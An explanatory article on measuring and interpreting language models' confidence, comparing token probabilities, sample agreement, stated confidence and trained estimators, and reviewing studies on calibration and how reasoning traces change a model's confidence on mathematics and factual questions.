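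A quiz player can use either wording about the same settled question. Ülkümen and colleagues give the example of someone who says she is 90 per cent sure that the capital of Turkey is Ankara. If she instead says that there is a 90 per cent chance that she answered correctly, she may be thinking about how often she is right when she feels this confident. She isn't claiming that Ankara has an objective chance of being the capital. But the two statements may deserve different numbers, as they did for the Konstanz students. Students in the first experiment thought that only about 64 per cent of the answers they had given with 71 to 80 per cent confidence were right. (The true figure was 70 per cent.)

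Wording is only a weak clue to what a speaker means, because many people say "chance" and "sure" without thinking about the difference. A listener who needs to know can ask the quiz player whether her 70 per cent is about Canberra or about how often she gets capitals right.

People may also bet differently on settled and unsettled outcomes. In 1970 Myron Rothbart and Mark Snyder compared guesses about a die before and after someone had thrown it. The people guessing after the throw had not seen the result, so a guess had a one in six chance of being right in both cases, but people were more confident and bet more before the throw. If quiz players are similarly reluctant to bet on an answer they know is already fixed, anyone who infers their credence from how much they will stake on Canberra may get a figure that is too low.

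## Reading a language model's confidence on a factual question

When Koriat's three students matched the same word pairs 20 times, they may have remembered some of their earlier answers. A language model can answer a question 20 times without seeing its earlier answers, as long as each attempt starts a new conversation. Researchers can also read probabilities from many models as they generate an answer. Several numbers could therefore be read as the model's confidence, but they are probabilities of different things.

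### Four signals

A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. As Keeling and Street explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), the model takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model might give "Canberra" 70 per cent and "Sydney" 30 per cent. This *token probability* is the probability of a piece of text. To get the probability of a longer answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of its tokens.

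A language model's token probabilities can change while the total probability it gives to a meaning stays the same. In an example from Dixon (2026), *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, a model assessing a patient gives "urgent review" 45 per cent and "immediate escalation" 15 per cent. When the same information is worded differently in the prompt, the model gives "urgent review" 20 per cent and "immediate escalation" 40 per cent. The two phrases mean the same thing and total 60 per cent both times, but someone who looked only at "urgent review" would think the model had become much less confident.

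*Sample agreement* is the share of repeated answers that agree. Anyone who can use the model can measure it, and they can count "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as the same answer. If the answer is a single token and the software samples from the model's own probabilities, the share approaches the token's probability as the number of samples grows.

Other methods estimate correctness directly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability of "True". They also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before choosing any particular answer. The first method still uses a token probability, but the token is now a judgment of the answer rather than part of it.

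Finally, a user can ask the model how sure it is, and it may write "90 per cent". This stated confidence is also generated text. Keeling and Street point out that the model samples it at random, much as it samples the answer, so it might write "80 per cent" if the user asked again.

### Fourteen answers out of twenty

Suppose a user asks a model 20 times for the capital of Australia. It answers "Canberra" 14 times and "Sydney" 6 times. She then asks how sure it is of "Canberra", and it writes "90 per cent". She also has an estimator trained to predict whether the model's answers are correct, which gives "Canberra" 80 per cent.

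| Signal | What it measures | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, 70% | How likely "Canberra" is to come next | About 70% of new attempts will say "Canberra" |
| Sample agreement, 14 of 20 | How often the model repeats itself | Probably between 48% and 85% of new attempts will say "Canberra" |
| Trained estimate, 80% | How often such answers were right in training | She can be about 80% confident in Canberra, if the estimate is calibrated on questions like this one |
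| Stated confidence, 90% | Which number the model wrote this time | Very little, until she knows how often its "90 per cent" answers are right |

Each of the 14 matching answers is a separate draw, but they all come from the same model with the same training. If that training had linked Australia too strongly with Sydney, the model might have said "Sydney" 14 times, and she would have measured the same agreement. So she should not multiply the odds as if each answer were independent evidence, just as she should not with teammates who all remember the same opera house.

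She should look at earlier questions on which about 14 of 20 samples agreed and the model also stated 90 per cent confidence. If the majority answer was right on 60 of 100 such questions, and she knows nothing else about Australia, her credence in Canberra should be about 60 per cent. She has no reason to average 70 and 90 per cent and settle on 80.

### The chance that the next answer is correct

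A model's next sampled answer can have an intermediate chance of being correct even though it is already settled that Canberra is the capital. If the model gives "Canberra" a token probability of 70 per cent, and the user keeps the same prompt and settings, about 70 per cent of its answers will be correct in the long run. Kadavath and colleagues use this share as the true value that a model's prediction of its own accuracy should match.

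Looking in an atlas would raise the user's credence in Canberra to nearly 1 but would not change how often the model says "Canberra", so the 70 per cent counts as a chance by the earlier test. Once the software has drawn "Sydney", though, that answer is wrong, and the 70 per cent applies only to later draws.

Most computers generate random numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting value. On Lewis's account, the next answer may therefore already have a chance of 1 or 0. Handfield and Wilson could still put that chance at 70 per cent, for the same reason they allow intermediate chances in poker.

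A user without an atlas has to estimate this chance. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident in Canberra and thinks the only alternative is Sydney. If Canberra is right, about 70 per cent of new samples will be correct. If Sydney is right, only about 30 per cent will be. She should expect the next answer to be correct with probability

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

So she should be 60 per cent confident in the majority answer but only 54 per cent confident in a new one. If she has to submit an answer, she is better off submitting the majority answer than asking again.

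### Settings that change the agreement

A user can change the 70 per cent without changing the model. Most models have a setting called *temperature*, which makes the lottery more or less even. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" are single tokens with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds between them:

(0.7 / 0.3)² ≈ 5.4 to 1

The model will then say "Canberra" about 84 per cent of the time, or about 60 per cent at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable token, so all 20 answers will agree. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, notes that this makes a model deterministic but does not make it correct.

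Another common setting limits the random draw to the most probable tokens. If the software keeps only enough tokens for their combined probability to pass 60 per cent, "Canberra" is the only one left, and the model again gives the same answer every time.

Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and not restricting which tokens can be sampled. This is sensible for measuring how often the model gives the same answer, but it doesn't guarantee calibration. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues had to use a temperature of 4.1 to calibrate GPT-4o's probabilities on questions with four options. At that temperature, a raw probability of 99 per cent, with the rest shared equally among the other three options, becomes about 57 per cent.

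### Calibration

Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options by letter. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. Models that had learned to predict their own success on trivia questions could partly tell which mathematics and coding questions they would get right, but the percentages they gave were poorly calibrated. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than another model's, which suggests that they had learned more than which questions are hard for everyone.

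In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) measured how often GPT-3 answered each type of arithmetic problem correctly, then trained it to state that percentage as its confidence in answers to problems of that type. The method was crude, since it could teach the model to state low confidence in "10 × 10 = 100" because most two-digit multiplications were hard for it.

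"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" (Lin et al., 2022) describes training GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction problems, then testing it on other kinds. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its average Brier score was 0.22 (lower is better), compared with 0.34 for a baseline that stated the same confidence every time. On multiplication and division, it did no better than that baseline.

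After a model has learned to predict text, developers now usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that this further training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. One reason may be that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

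Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also checked public reports on recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They present this as an illustration, not a complete survey, but it suggests that people using current models may have to compile their own calibration records.

They also warn that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Good calibration in one signal therefore doesn't show that the others are reliable.

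Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to the confidence implied by how much its answers vary. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer each training question several times and measured how much its answers differed. They used questions with known answers to convert this variation into a probability of error, then rewarded the model for stating a number close to that probability. The reward was based on the absolute distance between the two numbers. Because the target was usually between 0 and 1, the model did best by stating the target itself. If the target were always 0 or 1, the same reward would encourage exaggeration.

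The calibration measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Training reduced this gap from 42 percentage points to about 7 on a test of general-knowledge questions. A version trained with the Brier score as its reward reached about 16. On school mathematics problems, which neither version had trained on, the gap was 3 points for the first version and 33 for the Brier version. These differences are large, but they come from one small model, and the training may help less with models that start out better calibrated.

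### Discrimination and its cost

A well-calibrated model can still be as unhelpful as Dawid's forecaster, who gave the long-term frequency of rain as the forecast every day. To decide which answers to discard, a user needs discrimination, meaning that the model's confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives confidences of 90, 80 and 60 per cent to three correct answers, and 70 and 50 per cent to two wrong ones. There are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in all of them except 60 against 70. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about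 0.83.

A useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Adding ten points to every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. In the study by Jenane and colleagues, the untrained model scored 0.52 on the general-knowledge questions. Their training raised this to 0.82, and the Brier version reached 0.83.

Those figures are fairly typical of a good method. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In one earlier study, the average was 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks.

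They also simulated how many correct answers a user would lose by discarding the least confident answers to reduce errors. Their simulated model is well calibrated, has an AUROC of 0.71, and gets 25 per cent of its answers wrong. To cut the error rate to 5 per cent, the user would lose 52 per cent of the correct answers, or 390 of the 750 correct answers in every 1,000. With an AUROC of 0.85, she would still lose about 28 per cent, or 210. The loss falls below 5 per cent only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

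The exact losses depend on how Yona and colleagues distributed the simulated confidences. They also set a strict target, and a user who could tolerate 15 per cent errors would lose far fewer correct answers. But when many right and wrong answers have similar confidence, it is hard to discard the wrong ones without losing right ones too. Yona and colleagues propose that models keep doubtful answers and hedge each one to match the model's own uncertainty, a standard of honesty they call faithful uncertainty.

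They suspect that models may never be able to separate their right and wrong answers perfectly, and that most improvements in accuracy have come from models learning more facts. The individual models whose scores they quote, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, are now old. The format of the test also matters. On Kumaran and colleagues' four-option questions, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.90, but Gemma 3 27B's was only 0.62. Another language model had written the wrong options, and some were easy to rule out.

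### Whether confidence affects what a model does

A number that researchers extract from a model may play no part in its behaviour. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option on 1,000 questions, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, declining to answer.

GPT-4o declined 56.6 per cent of the time. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would decline than the difficulty of the question was. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the probability of declining by about 12 points. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

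This could still be only a correlation, so the researchers next intervened on Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity they could record and change. They took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence, and calculated the average difference in activity between the two groups. They then added or subtracted a small multiple of this difference while the model worked on new questions, a technique called *activation steering*.

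Without steering, Gemma declined to answer 28.2 per cent of the questions. It declined 66.5 per cent under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Among the questions it answered, the share correct fell from 59.2 per cent at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7 per cent at the high-confidence extreme, because it was answering questions it would otherwise have declined.

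Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the intervention's effect to a shift in confidence, but part of that may follow from how they defined confidence. For the intervention, they defined high and low confidence by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of declining. Because Gemma always chose the most probable option, pushing it towards "low confidence" was close to pushing it directly towards the fifth option, declining.

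The experiment with GPT-4o does not have this problem, because it measured the model's confidence before giving it the option to decline. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that something like confidence affects the decision whether to decline. They apply to multiple-choice questions that the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

Stated confidence also helped predict whether a model would decline to answer, even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for its token probabilities. They measured stated confidence in a separate step, showing each of four models its own answer and asking it to choose a phrase from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Stated confidence was only weakly related to the token probabilities, with a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4, and was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

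### Whether any of these numbers is a credence

Only a believer can have a credence, and it is unclear whether a language model is a believer. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who say a model is "70 per cent confident" usually mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to be honest, and Lin and colleagues had already noted that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. This worry makes sense only if the model could have its own confidence and misreport it.

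Keeling and Street think these researchers regard credences as real mental states that help to explain behaviour. On this view, a computer could have credences if its internal states played the same role as a person's. The main argument that models have them is that credences may best explain what models can do, such as keeping track of a simulated space they are moving through. Researchers have also trained small programs, called *probes*, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a sentence it is processing is true. The probes do better than chance, so the activity contains some information about truth.

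Keeling and Street find this evidence inconclusive. A model might perform the same tasks by exploiting patterns in language. A probe could also succeed if the model had something like desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even if a model represents sentences as true or false, it may not represent degrees of confidence in them.

They have a separate objection to the measurements, which would apply even if models had credences. Suppose a user asks, "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and the next token has these probabilities:

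- "Yes": 62 per cent
- "Sure" or "Absolutely": 8 per cent
- "No": 10 per cent
- "Probably": 12 per cent
- unrelated words: 8 per cent

Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 62 per cent. Adding words that mean the same thing gives 70 per cent. Counting only agreement and denial, and leaving out all other responses, gives 70/80, or 87.5 per cent. But "Probably" also expresses an attitude to the question, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12 per cent probability of saying "Probably" with a 70 per cent probability of agreeing. The numbers may also change if the user asks "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" instead.

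Sample agreement avoids some of these difficulties. Keeling and Street allow that it might track a credence at suitable settings, but they object that nobody has explained why it should. A person who is 70 per cent sure that Canberra is Australia's capital does not usually answer "Sydney" three times in ten, since she can say "Canberra" every time she has to name one city.

The objection about wording seems weaker, because people's confidence also depends on how someone asks. The quiz player's did, and her reports are somewhat erratic too, but few people would conclude that she has no credences. On Titelbaum's description, her number is a credence because it has many connections to her behaviour and her other attitudes.

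Two years after Keeling and Street wrote, Kumaran and colleagues found evidence of one such connection, in that a model's confidence seems to influence whether it declines to answer. They did not test whether the same internal state would also lead the model to look the answer up, refuse a bet, or become less confident in "Sydney is the capital". If it did all of these things, it would be much harder to deny that the model had something like a credence.

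A language model might not have a single credence in its answer. Gemma's internal activity just before it answered accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in its token-based confidence and 39 per cent of the variation in its stated confidence, and the two predictions were largely independent. If a model has 60 per cent confidence by one measure and 90 per cent by the other, and both affect whether it declines to answer, there may be no fact about which is its real credence.

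Dixon treats the probabilities of a model's phrases as measurements and calibrates them against cases where the correct probability is known. He makes no claim about what the model truly believes. After calibration, a total of 60 per cent for phrases meaning "urgent" might correspond to a 51 per cent probability that the patient's condition is urgent. He tested two models on professional text about financial markets, and the probabilities from their phrases did better than the numbers they printed when he asked for a probability.

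## Following a reasoning model's confidence through a mathematics problem

A reasoning model generates text, called a reasoning trace, as it works towards its final answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to many pages. The model's confidence may change along the way, as the confidence of the person calculating pi did each time she added a term.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small model with about 7 billion parameters. In the problem, one person has the flu, and after two rounds of infection 196 people have had it. The task is to find how many people each infected person infects per round. Before the model started, its stated confidence that it would solve the problem was 80 per cent. It then wrote down the equation 1 + x + x² = 196, which has no whole-number solution. It tried 13 and 14, and neither worked. It answered 14 anyway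 and lowered its stated confidence to 30 per cent.

The right answer is 13. The model had left out the people whom the first person infects in the second round. Including them makes the total (1 + x)², which is 196 when x is 13. It was reasonable for the model's confidence in 14 to fall after it found that 14 did not fit the equation. But to judge such changes in general, we need to know which claim each confidence figure was about.

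### Three claims to track

Suppose a model is partway through this problem. It is 60 per cent confident that the answer is 14 and 40 per cent confident that it is 13. It is about to try a second method, which gives the right one of these two answers nine times in ten and the wrong one otherwise. Its confidence could be about any of these claims:

- *Candidate claim:* 14 is the right answer.
- *Current-answer claim:* the answer it would give if it stopped at that moment is right.
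- *Final-answer claim:* the answer it gives when it has finished will be right.

The second method will give 14 with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. By Bayes' rule, the model should then be 0.54/0.58, or about 93 per cent, confident in 14. If the method gives 13 instead, the model's confidence in 14 should fall to 0.06/0.42, or about 14 per cent, and the model should switch its answer to 13 with about 86 per cent confidence.

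| Claim | Now | If the second method gives 14 | If it gives 13 | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate: "14 is right" | 60% | 93% | 14% | 60% |
| Current answer is right | 60% | 93% | 86% | 90% |
| Final answer will be right | 90% | 93% | 86% | 90% |

The model's expected future confidence in the candidate claim equals its present confidence, as coherence requires. The same is true of the final-answer claim, because the model can already take into account that it might switch to 13. But its confidence in its current answer should rise by 30 points on average, because the claim "my current answer is right" can change meaning. It means "14 is right" at first but may mean "13 is right" later, and the model will switch only if 13 has become more likely to be right.

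A model may reasonably report 60 per cent confidence now and predict that it will report 90 per cent later, if each number is its confidence in whichever answer it favours at the time. If both numbers are its confidence that the answer is 14, it should already report 90 per cent.

### Measuring confidence partway through

One method is to interrupt the trace. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) cut traces off at intervals of 10 per cent, from 0 to 100 per cent of their length. At each cut they added a marker that ends the reasoning, and the model then gave an answer and a confidence. This tracks the current-answer claim. Tracking the candidate claim would require asking about the same answer at every cut. An early cut may also produce an answer that the model would never have given if allowed to continue.

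Asking for the model's confidence before and after it solves the problem avoids the interruption but gives only two readings. The first has to be about the final-answer claim, since there is no answer yet. The second comes after the model has finished, so it can only be about whether the answer it gave is right.

With access to a model's internals, researchers can train a probe to predict correctness from the model's activity at each point in the trace. The probe tracks the final-answer claim if they label each point by whether the finished answer was right, and the current-answer claim if they label it by whether stopping there would have given a right answer. Researchers can use a probe without interrupting the model or relying on its self-reports, but the probe may fail on kinds of problem it was not trained on. It may also pick up information that the model doesn't use.

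A researcher can also copy the trace up to some point and have the model finish it many times. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose using the agreement among these continuations to decide when a model should stop reasoning. If the model says it is 95 per cent confident but only three of five continuations end in the same answer, its confidence exceeds the agreement, and under their rule it should stop. They acknowledge that the rule fails when every continuation repeats the same mistake.

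Continuations from a partial trace can be misleading unless they are compared with fresh attempts. If 12 of 20 fresh attempts at the flu problem end in 14, but 19 of 20 continuations from the middle of one trace do, that trace has committed the model to 14. The trace may contain good evidence for 14, or a wrong equation that every continuation relies on.

### Before and after solving

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, and told them not to attempt it yet. Each model then worked out an answer. Finally, Kale showed each model the problem and its answer again, and asked it to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The problems were 500 questions from a mathematics forum, 400 logic puzzles and 750 trivia questions.

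The table shows calibration error in percentage points, and discrimination as AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model and subject | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 38 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 19 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 48 | 29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 34 | 47 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
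| GPT-5.4, trivia | 20 | 19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 7 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The clearest improvement is in Claude's AUROC on mathematics. Its confidence before starting did not distinguish the problems it would solve from those it wouldn't, but its confidence afterwards separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. GPT-5.4 also did better on mathematics after solving, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. On the logic puzzles, Claude's calibration became clearly worse, probably because it had become more confident in wrong solutions, although calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Results on trivia hardly changed for either model, perhaps because an attempt to recall a fact gives a model less to check than a worked solution does.

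Finlay and colleagues trained models to state their confidence before and after attempting a mathematics problem. Each model attempted each problem 32 times. The target for its confidence before starting was the share of the 32 attempts that succeeded. The target for its confidence after an attempt was 1 if that attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. They scored both numbers by their squared distance from the target, as in the Brier score.

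These targets fit the rule about expected change. If the model solves a problem in 24 of 32 attempts, its best confidence estimate before starting is 75 per cent. Afterwards, its confidence should be higher on the 24 successes and lower on the 8 failures, but the average over all 32 should still be 75 per cent.

After training, they tested the 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter one on 1,000 new mathematics problems.

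| Model | Outcome | Average confidence before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Right | 79% | 84% |
| 7 billion | Wrong | 63% | 55% |
| 30 billion | Right | 94% | 87% |
| 30 billion | Wrong | 91% | 65% |

The smaller model solved 78 per cent of the problems, and its average confidence across all the problems barely changed, going from about 75 to 77 per cent. The larger model solved 82 per cent, and its average confidence fell from 93 to 83 per cent. An average fall of ten points is predictable, so its first estimate should have been lower. That estimate also barely distinguished the problems the model would solve from the ones it would not. Its second estimate was much closer to the share of problems solved and distinguished the two groups much better.

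On mathematics, the smaller model's calibration error after solving was 2.8 points, compared with 5.9 for the best method that used a single number. The larger model's was 2.2, compared with 2.3 for a competing method whose confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the larger model's error rose from 2.2 to 8.7 points, but the smaller model's fell slightly. On graduate-level science questions, which neither model had trained on, swapping made calibration worse for both. The mathematics errors are probably slightly understated for every method, because the researchers used the same 1,000 problems to choose which saved version of each model to report.

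### More confident in the same mistakes

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions. The only mathematics was a group of abstract algebra questions. On average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration, but on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy hardly rose and calibration got worse.

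They then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the model's average confidence. From low to high effort, this error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Mei and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning makes models more confident in wrong answers by reinforcing misguided thinking.

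But an ideal reasoner could show the same pattern. Suppose there are 1,000 problems like the flu example, where the model starts 60 per cent confident in one of two answers and then tries the second method. Its first answer is right on 600 problems and wrong on 400. The second method gives the same answer as the first on 540 of the 600 and on 40 of the 400. On those 40 problems, the model's confidence rises from 60 to 93 per cent even though its answer is wrong. That confidence is still justified, because the two methods agree on 580 problems and the answer is right on 540 of them, which is 93 per cent.

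Looking only at persistent mistakes selects the problems on which further work happened to mislead the model. Mei and colleagues' better evidence of overconfidence covers both right and wrong answers. Over all five sets, more effort led the models to state 85 to 100 per cent confidence more often, while the answers at those levels became less accurate. An ideal reasoner would not show this pattern, but very little of the evidence comes from mathematics.

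Hiremath and Hiremath theorise about how such overconfidence could arise. Since each new token depends on the text so far, an early guess may steer everything after it. The later steps then look consistent with the guess, and this consistency raises the model's confidence. In their experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, answered 47 trick questions about counting, sets, logic and space, under four prompts that required increasing amounts of reasoning. On one logic question, it gave the same wrong answer with 100 per cent confidence both without reasoning and after a brief explanation.

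The paper's main result is that calibration error was 4.4 points without reasoning, 10.4 with a little, 5.0 with more and 1.5 with the most. These figures can't be right if they describe the same answers as the rest of the paper, which reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 49 points without reasoning and by about 25 with the most. A model that is 25 points too confident on average must have a calibration error of at least 25, because errors in different groups can't cancel each other.

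Without those figures, their results look more favourable to reasoning. Accuracy rose from 46 to 74 per cent and the excess confidence roughly halved. Even this improvement is uncertain, because the researchers could use only 574 of 1,368 responses, and a model that is unsure may be more likely to give a response that they can't score. They tested a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, only without reasoning, so they didn't measure how reasoning affects confidence in larger models.

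### Evidence that reasoning improves stated confidence

Yoon and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion. They tested six reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, against ordinary models from the same families on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Jakub Podolak and Rajeev Verma also reported in 2025 that reasoning improves a model's stated confidence.

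Two of the six question sets in Yoon and colleagues were multiple-choice mathematics. The reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had a better average Brier score than its ordinary counterpart on both the easier set (0.12 compared with 0.17) and the harder one (0.22 compared with 0.30). Part of the gain may reflect better mathematics, because a confident model gets a better Brier score when more of its answers are right. AUROC improved for R1-Distill-Qwen on both sets but fell on both for another reasoning model, GLM-Z1.

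Yoon and colleagues explain this exception by the format of the test. An ordinary model tended to say 95 per cent when its answer was among the options. When it was not, the model picked the nearest option and said 85. Missing options told it that it had made a mistake, which wouldn't happen on an open question. (Their tables also print identical figures for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, so one set is probably a copying error and the count of 33 may be slightly off.)

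The researchers interrupted traces only on trivia questions, where stopping early made little difference to accuracy. In one trace, the model favoured Cleisthenes, the Athenian reformer, each time it was interrupted. Its confidence rose when it recalled that he had created a council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles. Across the trivia questions, the reasoning models became better calibrated as their traces went on, while the non-reasoning models showed no consistent improvement.

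They also edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen to see which parts mattered. On one trivia set, the model's calibration error was 4 points with the full trace. Removing the passages where the model considered alternatives or backtracked raised the error to 16 points, about the same as with no trace at all. Removing the passage where it discussed its own confidence raised the error to only 6. Forcing models to continue by adding "Wait" to the end of a trace did not reliably help. So the benefit seems to come from considering other answers rather than from writing more text.

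### Token probabilities after a trace

The studies so far all used stated confidence. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared several signals in models that answer questions about images. They tested four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on general knowledge, pet breeds, university-level questions and MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. They measured how well each signal ranked right answers above wrong ones.

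Reasoning usually made the models more accurate, but it made the probabilities of the answer's tokens a worse guide to which answers were right. Agreement among ten sampled answers stayed reliable and often improved. Results were mixed when the researchers asked a model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "yes".

A model usually reaches a conclusion in its reasoning trace before it writes its final answer. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches, but the trace moved towards 3 inches. As it did, the probability of "3 inches" rose sharply and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning. Longer traces went with lower confidence on average, so length alone did not cause the rise.

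The flu problem shows why agreement between repeated attempts is a better signal than token probability. Suppose that 60 per cent of a model's traces conclude that the answer is 14 and 40 per cent conclude that it is 13, and that the model then copies its conclusion into the final answer with 99 per cent probability. The token probability is 99 per cent whichever answer the model gives, so it can't separate good answers from bad ones. Ten fresh attempts would split about six to four, which would reveal the uncertainty.

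A token probability at the end of a trace is therefore about which words come next, not about any of the three claims. The probabilities of earlier steps may still be informative. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, averaged the token probabilities within each step of a solution and looked for patterns in how the averages changed. The patterns that marked wrong answers were similar across kinds of task, while those that marked right answers varied much more.

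### Why the findings differ

The experiments seem to disagree about whether reasoning improves confidence, but they measured different things.

| Study | Signal | Mathematics | What the number is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kale | Stated confidence | 500 forum questions | The final answer, before and after it exists |
| Finlay and colleagues | Stated confidence, after special training | 1,000 problems with numerical answers | The final answer, before and after it exists |
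| Mei and colleagues | Stated confidence | Abstract algebra only | The answer at each level of effort |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Stated confidence | Counting and set puzzles | The answer at each level of effort |
| Yoon and colleagues | Stated confidence | Two multiple-choice sets | The answer when the model stops |
| Welch and colleagues | Token probability and sample agreement | Problems with pictures | The next words, or how often attempts agree |

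The largest conflict, between the results on images and the work of Yoon and colleagues, mostly disappears once we separate stated confidence from token probabilities. Reasoning can improve a model's stated confidence while making its token probabilities worse.

The type of task also matters. A model can check the steps of a mathematical solution, and Kale's results for Claude suggest that this helps. More reasoning about an obscure fact may add plausible text without adding evidence, which would explain the results on SimpleQA. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with model size, so results from an 8-billion-parameter model may not apply to the much larger systems that many people use.

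A further reason is that calibration error can fall even when confidence has not improved. If a model always gives 95 per cent confidence and reasoning raises its accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, its calibration error falls from 35 to 15 points. Mei and colleagues found a strong link between accuracy and calibration, with all four of their models better calibrated on the sets where they were more accurate. So when reasoning makes a model much more accurate, as it often does in mathematics, a drop in calibration error is weak evidence that the model has become a better judge of its own answers. AUROC is more useful here because a model that always gives the same confidence scores 0.5 however accurate it is.

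### Justified and self-reinforcing rises

Confidence in a candidate answer should rise when the answer passes a check that a wrong answer would probably have failed. Suppose a model is 40 per cent confident that the answer to the flu problem is 13. It then simulates the two rounds: 1 person infects 13, and those 14 people infect 182 more, which makes 196. If a wrong answer had only a one in twenty chance of passing this check, the model's confidence should rise to

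0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 93 per cent.

If the model only writes "so the answer is 13" again, its confidence should stay at 40, because it could have repeated a wrong answer just as easily. A rise caused by that repetition would be self-reinforcing.

A single trace rarely proves which kind of rise occurred, but the two kinds should look different over many problems. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that does not need an answer key. The test compares a model's first confidence in a claim with how that confidence changes as the model reasons. If the model updates well, its first confidence should not predict the change. If its confidence tends to rise for claims it already favoured and fall for claims it doubted, its reasoning is probably reinforcing its starting opinion.

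Their score is the slope of the best-fit line that uses a model's starting confidence to predict how much that confidence changes. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject where a model reasoned by itself. On questions about future events, the average slope was 0.037, so a claim that started at 80 per cent gained about 2 points more per reasoning step than one that started at 20. On matters of opinion, the difference was about 6 points. For future events, higher scores were also associated with less accurate forecasts.

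He and colleagues did not test mathematics. They also used another language model to judge how confident each passage sounded, and the opening lines of a trace may not yet show what the reasoning model favours. If its view only becomes clear later, its confidence will seem to grow even though nothing has reinforced it. Random errors in the first rating are less of a worry, because a rating that is too high by accident tends to be followed by a lower one, which would make the slope negative.

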